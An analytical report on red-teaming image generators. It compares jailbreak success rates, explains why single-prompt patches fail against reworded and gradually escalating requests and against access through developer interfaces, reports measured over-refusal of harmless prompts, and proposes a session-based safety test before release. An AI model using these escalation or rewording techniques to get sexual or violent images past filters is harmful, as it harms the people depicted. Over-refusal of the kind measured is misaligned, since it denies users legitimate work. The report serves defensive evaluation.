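The tests behind OpenAI's 0.9% for Images 2.0 and RISE's 3.27% for GPT-Image-2 differ in much more than whether the prompts adapt, so comparing the two figures doesn't establish that an adaptive attack is nearly four times as effective.

| | OpenAI's test | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Fixed list | Written by a program that learns from results |
| Content | All the categories OpenAI tracks | Female nudity |
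| Unit of counting | One image | One prompt with three chances |
| Grader | Consensus of ten automated judgements | People, after an automated first check |
| What counts | Any violation of OpenAI's policy | Explicit violations only |

The difference between counting per prompt and counting per call could alone explain most of the gap. A successful RISE prompt produced one to three violating images, so a rate of 3.27% per prompt is equivalent to 1.1% to 3.3% per call, and at the lower end the two results would be almost the same. RISE also chose its prompts for their success, which should raise its rate, but it counted only explicit nudity, which should lower it.

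Test results may also depend on how the generator is accessed. RISE sent its prompts through developer interfaces, and OpenAI described its test as covering the whole safety system. AI or Not's *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused some requests for fake identity documents in its app but fulfilled the same requests through the developer interface. AI or Not sells tools that detect AI-made content, and its headline is misleading because the 92% is a share of 75 attempts, not of models. Still, the difference it reports is a good reason not to assume that a rate measured in the app applies to the developer interface, or the reverse.

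An adaptive test does not always produce a higher failure rate than a public benchmark. *A Safety Report*, an evaluation of several AI models, gives Nano Banana Pro a safe rate of 52% on the public benchmark T2ISafety. The implied failure rate of 48% is far above any rate RISE achieved for nudity on Nano Banana 2, a related Google model. The benchmark may use a broader definition of unsafe content or prompts that are easier to fulfil. According to Infobae, Kharlapenko told Ars Technica that the field has no agreed minimum standards for measuring such weaknesses.

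To learn how much adaptation adds, a tester would have to run a fixed list of prompts and an adaptive search against the same version of a product, with the same grader, category and number of images. Neither OpenAI nor White Circle has published that comparison for a commercial image generator.

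## Why fixing one prompt at a time is hard to sustain

A developer that patches one reported prompt at a time has to continue for as long as people find new ones. The reasons to doubt that this can work for long are partly true. A patch covers only some of the wordings that lead to an image, and the model can still draw the image. New versions reopen old gaps, and each repair starts only after somebody has found the flaw. But a good patch can do more than these objections suggest.

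### Many wordings for one request

People can word one request in a huge number of ways, and a list containing only the reported wording blocks just one of them. If six words in a sentence each have three acceptable substitutes, the sentence has 4⁶, or 4,096, versions before anyone changes the word order or the language.

A trained classifier does better because it can respond to features that many versions of a prompt share. It can still leave gaps, such as those White Circle's program found after the researchers tightened their filter.

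Perhaps only a small fraction of the 4,096 versions work as jailbreaks. In the second ChatGPT flaw, a word or two made the difference between a funny picture and a violent one. But the developer has to block every version that works, while a user needs to find only one.

Escalation makes patching harder because there may be no single prompt to block. If every instruction in a session is ordinary, blocking any one of them will mostly affect people who meant no harm. Checking the whole session could help, but that is a new safeguard rather than a patch for a reported prompt.

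### What the filter leaves in place

Changing a filter doesn't change what the model can generate. OpenAI's Images 2.5 models, for example, depend heavily on filters to stop sexual content. Anyone who finds a new way past such filters gets the same image the model could have generated before the patch.

This objection is not decisive, because many of these abilities have legitimate uses. A film-maker or a medical teacher may need a convincing picture of a wound, and a company that hosts its own model can always keep a filter in front of it. The objection is much stronger for models that people can download. As the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains, users can disable the safeguards around these models, and the developer cannot patch a jailbreak in a copy that somebody else runs.

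### New versions and old gaps

A patch may stop working after the next release. The first ChatGPT flaw returned after OpenAI had probably replaced the image model, and White Circle reported higher jailbreak success rates on newer versions of two products. A new feature can have the same effect, as the edit button on X did for Grok.

More capable models are not necessarily harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in text models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands input that an older, weaker filter does not. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them.

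Developers can prevent some of these failures by saving every reported jailbreak and trying it again on each new version. This would catch old gaps that have reopened, but not gaps that new features create.

### How many flaws are open at once

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple estimate of the backlog. In the long run, the average number of open flaws, L, equals the rate at which new flaws appear, λ, multiplied by the average time each one stays open, W:

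L = λ × W

If three new flaws appear each month and each stays open for a month and a half, an average of 4.5 are open at any time. The developer could fix every one of them and still have several open on a typical day. These numbers are only an illustration, but the average number of open flaws always equals the rate at which they appear multiplied by the repair time, provided the developer keeps up with the reports.

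The average number of open flaws depends on whether each flaw is counted from its discovery or from its report to the developer. Mindgard found the first ChatGPT flaw 40 days before OpenAI confirmed a fix, but reported it only 13 days before. At three such flaws a month, an average of 1.3 would be open at any time if counted from the report, and four if counted from discovery. Even four would be too low if other people had found the flaws earlier and told nobody.

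Failed patches add to the backlog. If half of all patches leave a working variant, and each further attempt takes six weeks, the average flaw needs two patches. The average number of open flaws then rises from 4.5 to nine.

The backlog can also grow very quickly when a team is working near its limit. Suppose that reports arrive at random, the team fixes one flaw at a time, and repair times vary widely. The average number of open flaws is then given by the standard formula L = λ / (μ − λ), where λ is the number of flaws reported each month and μ is the number the team can fix in a month. A team that can fix 11 flaws a quarter, or about 3.7 a month, would have an average of 4.5 open if three new ones arrived each month. A 10% rise in reports would double that backlog to nine, while a 10% increase in repair speed would cut it to about three.

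The count gives every flaw equal weight, but one that lets users undress real people is worse than four that produce gory cartoons. A prompt that thousands of people are sharing is also more urgent than one known only to a research team. The model leaves out how often each jailbreak works and whether one patch could close several flaws at once. Because it gives an average, it also doesn't show the burst of reports that may follow a new release. A developer could reasonably accept a longer backlog if it fixed the most harmful and best-known flaws within a day.

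### What broader filters cost

A developer could avoid many of these repairs by blocking more broadly, so that one change covers thousands of wordings. But a broader filter also refuses more legitimate requests, which are far more common than violating ones.

Suppose a provider receives a million requests, and 1,000 of them break the rules. A narrow filter stops 80% of the violating requests and wrongly refuses 0.1% of the legitimate ones. A broad filter stops 95% of the violating requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the legitimate ones.

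| | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|
| Violating requests stopped, out of 1,000 | 800 | 950 |
| Legitimate requests refused, out of 999,000 | 999 | 9,990 |
| Share of all refusals that are mistakes | 56% | 91% |

The broad filter stops 150 more violating requests but refuses 8,991 more legitimate ones, or about 60 for each additional violating request it stops. Refusing 60 legitimate requests may be acceptable if it prevents a sexual image of a real person, but it is harder to justify if it prevents a picture that is merely tasteless.

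A second, more careful check can reduce the number of legitimate requests refused. The provider could send only the requests flagged by the broad filter, about 1% of the traffic, to a slower model. Suppose that model clears 90% of the legitimate requests and upholds 95% of the correct refusals. Together, the two checks would stop about 900 violating requests and wrongly refuse 999 legitimate ones. The narrow filter wrongly refuses the same number but stops only 800 violating requests. The benefit would be smaller if both models tended to misjudge the same requests.

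### Measured refusals of harmless requests

Image generators refuse harmless requests, in some cases very often. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems on prompts that sounded risky but asked for acceptable pictures, such as a scene from a video game, and on a harmful version of each prompt. The table gives the average share of each set that the systems refused.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
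|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL·E 3 through the developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Ordinary users would not see these refusal rates, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately looked for prompts near the boundary and kept those that another model tended to refuse. Developers have also replaced most of the tested systems with newer ones. The test measures how well the filters could tell similar requests apart, an ability a developer would need before broadening a patch.

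The ChatGPT version of DALL·E 3 refused 19 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the developer version did, but also 33 points more of the harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues suspect that both versions used the same filters, with stricter settings in ChatGPT. If so, the stricter settings added more mistaken refusals than correct ones on a test with nearly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

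Across systems and subjects, Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.898 between safe responses to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless ones. Some of this correlation is built into the measure, since they counted every refusal of a harmful prompt as safe. Even if a filter refused prompts at random, raising its refusal rate would improve its results on harmful prompts and worsen them on harmless ones. The correlation therefore doesn't prove that a safer system must refuse more harmless prompts. The developer version of DALL·E 3 refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro, so a better trade-off was already possible.

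On prompts about illegal activities, the ChatGPT version refused a larger share of harmless requests (74%) than harmful ones (67%), and FLUX1.1-Pro had a similar problem. Cheng and colleagues suggest that some systems rely heavily on sensitive words. A developer that responds to each report by adding more such words could worsen both the refusal of harmless requests and the acceptance of harmful ones, because people may need those words for harmless requests and can phrase harmful requests without them.

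*SafeEditor* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measured false alarms in four published filters, using prompts from OVERT and elsewhere. On the OVERT set, the filters wrongly rejected between 0.8% and 31.4% of the safe cases, with LlavaGuard at 10.5%. LlavaGuard had made almost no such mistakes in Choi and colleagues' test of political images. The two tests used different rules, but they also used different pictures, and a filter that looks precise on easy cases may be much less precise on difficult ones.

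To compare the four filters, a developer would need to know how many violating images each one caught as well as its false-alarm rate. A filter that never rejected anything would have a false-alarm rate of zero, so the filter with the 0.8% rate is not necessarily the best.

### What patching does well

Even a narrow patch stops people who only copy a known jailbreak. If 1,000 people copy a prompt from a forum and 5% of them are willing to rework it, blocking the original wording stops the other 950. The patch would do little against determined attackers, but casual ones may be the larger group.

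A patch can also make a jailbreak less reliable without stopping it. If the patch lowers the chance of success from 50% to 1% per try, the average number of tries needed rises from two to 100. This discourages some people and gives the provider many more failed requests to help identify those who keep trying.

The best argument for patching is that one report can help a developer block attacks that nobody has reported yet. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on text models in *Rapid Response*. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, chose six jailbreak strategies, including the escalating attack Crescendo, and gave each defence a few successful examples of every strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar examples per strategy so that the defence could learn more than the original wording.

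Their best defence was a classifier that checked the user's input, trained on these examples and on harmless requests. After training on one real example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same form by 99.6%, averaged across three text models. It cut the success rate of variants it had not seen by 93.6%. The harmless requests came from real ChatGPT conversations, and the classifier refused only slightly more of them than before.

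Without the generated examples, the same method left an average attack success rate of 12% across familiar and unfamiliar attacks. With 1,000 examples per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Another defence, which used the examples to write text-matching rules, also worked well against familiar attacks but lost much more of its effectiveness against the variants. A similar difference could explain why a small rewording gets past one patch but not another.

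These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the variants in advance, not in response to the defence. They warn that an attacker who knew how the system adapted might find ways to exploit it. The experiments also used text models from 2024. An image generator has to check images as well as text, because a classifier trained only on prompts would miss some violations that depend on an uploaded photograph.

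Peng and colleagues also argue that rapid response works best when each failure does little harm, because the developer then has time to learn from the first few. A gory picture seen only by the person who asked for it may meet that condition, but a single sexual image of a real person can cause serious harm.

### How hard text models are to jailbreak

Later tests of text models suggest that sustained work on safeguards can make jailbreaks much harder, though not impossible. When the UK AI Security Institute published its first trends report, which covered models released up to October 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests.

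The institute also compared two systems released six months apart. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes because an attack that was already public still worked. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. At least part of this roughly fortyfold difference therefore comes from blocking known attacks. The institute attributes the wider improvement to extra safety training, live monitoring and faster repair of universal jailbreaks, so patching was only one of several causes.

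This progress may not carry over to image generators. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute notes that a subject with few legitimate uses can be easier to defend. Pictures of injuries, political protests and people at the beach have many legitimate uses, so image generators probably face a harder problem.

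In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, published a broader test of attacks on four text models. Its researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). They asked about weapons and cyberattacks, and called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

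| Text model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) proposes a minimum standard built entirely from defences that developers already use. The results suggest that a developer can block large numbers of known attacks, including new combinations of them, which is good evidence that patching is not futile. But the test did not look for new techniques, so a result of zero does not mean that a model has no jailbreaks.

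An earlier test of GPT-5.5 shows that a skilled team can still get around a model's safeguards. The UK institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from confirming whether the final version worked, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports.

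For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and is still testing the models after release. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of patching, because the company no longer has to wait for outsiders to find every flaw. The search may have contributed to FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol, as may other safeguards. A smaller company may not be able to afford a search on this scale.

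### Removing a concept from the training data

A developer could try to make the model unable to draw an unwanted image, rather than block every prompt that might produce it. One way is to remove certain pictures from the model's training data. If this worked perfectly, the wording of the request would no longer matter.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, by Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, tests this approach for the most serious category of forbidden image. Removing only illegal material from the training data is not enough, because a model can combine things it learned from separate pictures. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies have pledged to follow their recommendations.

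The researchers could not lawfully or ethically test the forbidden images, so they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute. Like the forbidden images, it combines two things that a model can learn separately. They removed pictures of children from two public datasets, trained models on what remained, and asked people to judge whether the models could still produce a child wearing glasses.

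The first difficulty was finding all the pictures of children. The researchers compared more than 20 automated methods of detecting children in images and captions, and the best found 94%. Training datasets can contain billions of pictures, so the 6% it missed could amount to millions.

Those remaining pictures were enough to weaken the protection. The filtered models produced the substitute with high probability within 12 prompts. Filtering did have some effect, as the people in these images looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models. But this result falls far short of the standard used by Creţu and colleagues, who consider a model secure only if success would take an unreasonably long time, such as 20 years.

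Anyone who can retrain a model can restore what the developer filtered out of its training data, even if the filtering was perfect. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives limited protection to models that companies host on their own servers and none to models that people can download. A company that hosts its model would normally also screen prompts and images, so training-data filtering could still be useful as one of several defences.

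The method also damaged the models' ability to draw harmless subjects. It became harder to get pictures of playgrounds, or of young women when the prompt asked for a woman or a mother. The researchers describe an earlier model that apparently could not draw people at all because its developers had removed all pictures of people from its training data. This prevented the harmful images but would make a commercial image generator far less useful.

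Glasses are an imperfect substitute for the forbidden category because they are common and easy to recognise. The model may learn to combine them with a face more readily than it combines the elements of a forbidden image, but the researchers had no lawful way to measure any difference.

For sexualised images of real adults, filtering the training data would probably help even less. Creţu and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could still produce sexual content after its developers had tried to remove it. Removing a particular person from the data would not solve the problem either, because users of an editing tool supply that person's likeness in the photograph they upload.

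### Changing the request or correcting the picture

A developer can also train a model to answer a forbidden request with a safe picture. OpenAI's thinking mode does this, and it produced far fewer violating images than instant mode in the company's own test. Unlike a block on one wording, this training may carry over to requests nobody has reported. The user also gets a picture instead of a refusal, although it may not be what they wanted.

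Rewriting a prompt to avoid a refusal can remove too much of its meaning. Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmless prompts that might be refused unnecessarily. For prompts about illegal activities, this cut the refusal rate of DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. For prompts related to sexual content, 66% kept it. A system that rewrites most requests could therefore refuse very few but often fail to draw what people asked for.

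SafeEditor, Zhang and colleagues' method, works on the finished picture instead. A model checks whether the image is safe and, if necessary, makes a small change. It then checks the new version and can edit it again. The researchers compared SafeEditor with PromptGuard and SAFREE, two methods that change the request, using about 4,900 harmful prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last column gives the CLIP score, an automated measure of how closely a picture matches its prompt.

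| Method | Safe images | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 85.3% | 33.6 |
| PromptGuard | 96.9% | 25.1 |
| SAFREE | 93.8% | 32.3 |
| SafeEditor | 94.4% | 32.6 |

SafeEditor reduced the share of unsafe images from 14.7% to 5.7% while keeping the pictures close to what the user requested. PromptGuard was safer, but its pictures matched the prompts much less closely, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a serious loss of usefulness. Some loss is desirable, however, because these prompts were harmful and a safe picture should not match them perfectly. SafeEditor's advantage over SAFREE is only half a percentage point, which could easily be chance.

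Zhang and colleagues report that SafeEditor wrongly rejected 0.13% of safe cases on the OVERT set, far fewer than the ordinary filters. This comparison favours SafeEditor because they counted a rejection only if it still classified the picture as unsafe after three rounds of editing. A harmless picture that it changed unnecessarily and then accepted would not count as a mistake. For a fair comparison, they would also need to report how often SafeEditor altered pictures that were already safe.

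The safety labels may also make the method look better than it is. GPT-4o judged the pictures in the comparison with ordinary filters, and it also wrote the judgements used to train SafeEditor. If GPT-4o consistently misses some kind of violation, SafeEditor could have learned to miss it too.

Like other checks on the finished picture, this correction could work on variants that a prompt filter has never seen. But the system first has to detect the problem, and making a picture slightly less explicit would not make up for missing consent. A user could also ask for the removed detail again in the next turn, starting from the corrected picture. Zhang and colleagues used fixed sets of prompts, so their results do not show how well SafeEditor would handle such follow-up requests.

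## What a test before release would have to measure

Escalation happens over a session, so a test for it has to count sessions instead of prompts or images. The tester also has to be able to choose each prompt in response to the last image, which a fixed list doesn't allow. None of the main published tests meets both requirements. OpenAI scored single prompts, the program that Kharlapenko and colleagues built sent each prompt without any history, and Leng and colleagues ran real sessions but wrote every prompt in advance. A developer could combine the strengths of all three in one test.

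### Scoring every turn

A four-point scale would be enough to show the gradual part of escalation.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Harmless |
| 1 | Close to the limit but allowed |
| 2 | Breaks a rule |
| 3 | Breaks a rule seriously |

A score of 2 or 3 counts as a violation. Each category, such as violence or sexual content, needs its own written criteria for the four scores, and the tester has to settle them before the test begins. Kharlapenko and colleagues revised their criteria during small pilot runs and then froze them. A tester who adjusts the criteria after seeing the results could change the violation rate without meaning to.

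A test should record refusals separately from the risk scores of images. On Lee and colleagues' scale, a refusal scores 0 and a harmless image scores 1, which works for single prompts but can mislead when scores are averaged over a session. A user who got four refusals and four high-risk images would average 1.5, halfway between a harmless image and a moderate-risk one. One turn can also return several images, as in the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, and that turn should get the score of its worst image.

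The grader should compare each picture with both the previous one and the first. If sₜ is the score at turn t, the change since the last turn is sₜ − sₜ₋₁ and the total drift is sₜ − s₁. In this invented session, the score never rises by more than one point per turn.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Change since the last turn | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
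| Drift since the first turn | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

An alarm with a two-point threshold would go off at turn 5 if it measured drift, but never if it measured only the change between consecutive turns. Developers can still use the change between turns to identify which request to investigate.

When a user uploads a photograph, the grader should compare later pictures with it. A picture of someone in swimwear may break no rule, but it could be a violation if the original showed the same person in office clothes. The grader therefore also has to judge whether the person is still recognisable. This has become more important as the products have improved. An older model might have made the person unrecognisable after several edits, but Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found that ChatGPT Images 2.5 was much better than its predecessor at preserving people's likenesses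 and allowed more detailed editing.

In the hateful picture stories, every picture could score 0 while the series broke the rules. The grader should therefore also score all the pictures so far as a group and use the higher of the two scores for the turn.

### A tester who adapts, within a budget

The tester, either a person or a program, should have a goal for each session and choose each request after seeing the last result. Almost any filter will eventually fail against a tester with unlimited tries, so the failure rate means little unless the tester also reports the limit on requests. A simple limit would be eight requests per session, including retries.

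A session test should separate practice from measurement, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did, with new goals in the measurement stage. A rate taken from the practice sessions would mix early failures with approaches chosen because they had happened to work. Preparation should have its own budget, which should stay the same from one version to the next. Otherwise, a newer model could look worse only because its tester was better prepared.

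The test should use the product that people will get, with image editing on and every filter active. Memory should also be on if the product has it, because a chatbot that remembers earlier sessions may carry part of an escalation into a new one. Memory makes sessions on the same account dependent on each other, so half the sessions could use fresh accounts and half could use accounts with a history. The tester should test the app, the website and the developer interface separately, because Grok's safeguards differed between them.

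Developers should not exempt test accounts from suspension. If the provider suspends an account at turn 5, the session ends there, and the test should record that the product stopped it.

### Ordinary sessions and checks on the grader

A product can pass by refusing too much, so the tester also has to run harmless sessions of the same length, with the same features switched on. Some should be typical, such as removing a stranger from a holiday picture and then brightening the sky. Others should be close to what the rules forbid, such as adding a fake wound to an actor for a horror film. The tester should report results for the two kinds separately, because a filter may handle typical sessions almost perfectly and still refuse many of the borderline ones.

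Human reviewers have to check the automated grader, and its errors matter more in a session test than in a test of single images because each session contains several images it could wrongly flag. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless images, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one image in 7.7% of harmless eight-turn sessions (1 − 0.99⁸). If a test reported harmful images in 10% of sessions, most of those results could therefore be grader errors.

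Reviewing only the flagged pictures would correct false alarms but not missed violations. On a sample labelled by people, the grader used by Kharlapenko and colleagues found 71% of the explicit violations from GPT-Image-2 and 91% of those from Nano Banana 2. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of unflagged pictures. If they checked 300 and found no violations, the true share of violations among unflagged pictures could still be about 1%.

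Human review matters more when the tester is adaptive, because a program that learns from a grader also learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that one older attack succeeded on 55 of 75 prompts according to its own grader, but on only five according to theirs.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs 200 adaptive sessions of eight turns each on a new image generator, and human reviewers confirm at least one violation in 22 of them.

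| Turn | First violations at this turn | Sessions with a violation so far | Share of all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1% |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5% |
| 6 | 6 | 16 | 8% |
| 7 | 4 | 20 | 10% |
| 8 | 2 | 22 | 11% |

A test of the first turn alone would find no violations in 200 attempts. The upper 95% confidence limit after n attempts without a violation is roughly 3/n, so the test would put the true first-turn rate at no more than about 1.5%. The session rate is 11%. A larger test of the same kind would be more misleading, because 1,600 first turns without a violation would lower the limit to about 0.2% while the session rate stayed the same.

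A four-turn test of the same product would give 2.5%, and a test longer than eight turns would probably give more than 11%, because new violations were still appearing at turn 8.

With 22 violating sessions out of 200, the 95% interval for the violation rate is about 7% to 16%. It should be wider if the sessions share goals. If the tester used 50 goals four times each, and sessions with the same goal had a correlation of 0.3, the 200 sessions would provide about as much information as 105 independent ones (200 / (1 + 3 × 0.3)). The interval would then be about 6% to 18%.

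The test would report four main measures. The last two results in this table are also invented.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Session violation rate | Sessions with any score of 2 or 3, out of all adaptive sessions | 22 of 200 (11%) |
| Turn of the first violation | Median over the sessions that had one | Turn 6 |
| Highest severity reached | Sessions that reached a score of 3, out of all adaptive sessions | 7 of 200 (3.5%) |
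| Wrongly refused ordinary requests | Refusals, out of all requests in 200 ordinary sessions | 12 of 1,600 (0.75%) |

To measure the highest severity, the tester has to continue after the first violation, but can stop once a picture gets the maximum score of 3. The tester should also report the share of ordinary users' sessions interrupted by a refusal. If the 12 refusals fell in ten different sessions, that share is 5%.

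This doesn't prove that the small steps caused the violations, because eight turns also give the tester eight chances. A forbidden request with a 1.5% chance of success would succeed at least once in eight independent tries 11.4% of the time, which is close to the session rate in the example. For comparison, the tester needs to request each of the same 200 goals directly eight times, each time in a new session. If 3% of the goals succeeded this way, the success rate of the escalating sessions would be eight percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 13 points.

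The risk seems to have built up over the session. Only two of the 22 first violations came in the first three turns, compared with the eight or nine expected if every turn had the same chance of failure.

### How to test a patch

Developers can use the same approach after release. They would first rerun the reported case many times, because one refusal may be luck. They would then run variants that someone else has written and that the people who built the patch have not seen. They would also run harmless requests with similar wording to check whether the patch blocks them. In this invented example, a variant counts as working if it gets past the patch at least once in ten runs.

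| Test | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported case, run 40 times | Worked 20 times | Worked 0 times |
| 50 unseen variants | 30 worked | 12 worked |
| 200 similar harmless requests | 4 refused | 14 refused |

The first row looks like a complete repair, but the case could still work up to about 7% of the time. In the second row, two in five of the variants that had worked still worked. In the third, refusals of harmless requests rose from 2% to 7%. These counts were missing from the dispute over OpenAI's patches.

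Replaying an escalating session is harder than replaying a single prompt because the system will draw something different the second time. A saved instruction may refer to an object that is missing from the new picture, and the attempt then fails for a reason unrelated to the patch. The tester should keep the goal and the general approach but adapt the wording to the new pictures.

The developer should then run the whole collection of saved cases on every new version and compare the results case by case. Suppose eight of 100 saved cases work on the current version and eight work on the next. If only three cases work on both, the new version has closed five gaps and reopened five others, even though the total is unchanged.

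But saved cases lose their value as a measure of general safety. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 2,048 prompts that an earlier research project had offered as a test set for image services. An automated grader counted 0.8% as working on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2, yet the researchers' own search found new prompts that worked on both. Unseen variants are also no longer unseen once developers have studied the failures, so an independent tester would have to keep writing new ones.

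### Which results should delay a release

The developer should set the limits before anyone sees the results, since a release date creates pressure to explain a bad result away. A reasonable rule would delay the release in any of these cases:

- The tester can repeatedly produce a violation of the worst kind, such as a sexual image of a real person who has not consented.
- The upper limit of the session rate is above an agreed ceiling.
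- The new version is clearly worse than the one it replaces.

With a ceiling of 2%, the product in the example would fail by a wide margin. A product with no violations in 200 sessions would pass, because the upper limit on its violation rate is 1.5%. One violation would raise that limit to about 2.4%, and the tester would have to run more sessions to decide whether the product passes. The rule should set the number of extra sessions in advance, or a developer could keep testing until the product passed by chance.

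A ceiling of 2% is only an example. It would probably be too high for sexual images of real people and may be stricter than necessary for gory cartoons. The test also needs a limit on wrongly refused requests, so that developers cannot meet the ceiling by blocking most editing.

A failed test doesn't have to delay the whole product. If all the violations came from edits to uploaded photographs of people, the developer could disable that feature and release the rest.

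At present, developers mostly make this decision themselves, sometimes with outside help. For Images 2.0, OpenAI chose to have a bioweapons expert examine pictures that might help a novice make dangerous substances. The expert judged a limited number of them accurate enough to potentially help, so OpenAI decided to apply the safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability.

An independent tester could measure and publish the session rate, and a manager outside the product team could decide whether to approve the release and give reasons. This would still depend on the developer's goodwill. For example, X Corp. and xAI declined to suspend Grok Imagine when Canada's privacy commissioner recommended it. Only a regulator with legal powers could force a delay, and it would need technical staff who could tell a failed test from a badly designed one.

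### What existing benchmarks cover

Leng and colleagues' benchmark is the closest to this design, but its sessions are short and it covers only one kind of content. Leng and colleagues used its harmless stories to test the detectors and the monitor, so the benchmark does not measure how often the image generators themselves refuse ordinary sessions.

Lee and colleagues' benchmark adds a severity scale and four-turn editing, but it too uses prepared prompts. OpenAI says its evaluations now focus less on matching images to a list of categories and more on judging the real risk of harm from the output. This approach would suit a session test well, because the harm often depends on what came before a picture. However, the rates OpenAI has published for Images 2.0 and 2.5 still describe images and prompts rather than sessions.

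### What the law allows and requires

A tester who checks whether a system can produce child sexual abuse images, the most serious category, may commit a crime if it does. British law has recently begun to address this problem. According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies were either legally blocked from such testing or faced significant legal risk, so developers could not find out when their safeguards failed. The same applied to extreme pornography and to intimate images made without consent.

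Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a legal defence for testers they authorise. The power came into force on 29 June 2026. It covers testing whether a technology can create prohibited material and investigating whether somebody built or adapted it to do so. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds and removes child sexual abuse images online. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that testers would be able to examine models before release, although some campaigners wanted the government to go further.

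The Act permits this testing but does not require it. The defence also depends on further regulations, which Parliament must approve and ministers do not appear to have made yet. They may set conditions and fees, and create fines for authorised testers who break the conditions. Such controls are sensible for this material, but they could discourage small organisations from applying.

The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for generating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) states that the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. The offence had not come into force by August 2026.

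Until the defence is available, testers have to leave this category out, as Leng and colleagues did, or use a harmless substitute, as Creţu and colleagues did. A developer therefore cannot assume that a good overall session rate applies to the category where failure would be worst.

Sexualised images of adults are easier to test because testers can use photographs of themselves with one another's agreement, as the Reuters reporters did. Creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent has been a crime in Britain since 6 February 2026, as Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* explains.

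Other British rules concern illegal content on services that people already use. Mondaq reports that in early 2026 the Online Safety Act, which covers social networks and search engines, did not generally apply to stand-alone chatbots. *AI chatbots to face strict online safety rules in UK* (Ziady, 2026) describes the government's plan to make chatbot providers protect users from illegal content or face fines. A provider might use a session test to meet such a duty, but the plan as Ziady describes it did not require one.

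Ofcom's next measures also apply after release. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*, services will have to ban users who generate such material, and some will have to use automated tools to find previously unidentified images. Ofcom expects these duties to begin in early 2027 if Parliament approves them.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a general testing duty because it requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing. Whether this applies to a particular image generator depends on how the law classifies the underlying model, and the Act does not specify a session rate. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent after the person depicted reports them, but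 it does not require developers to test anything before release.

### Calls for independent tests

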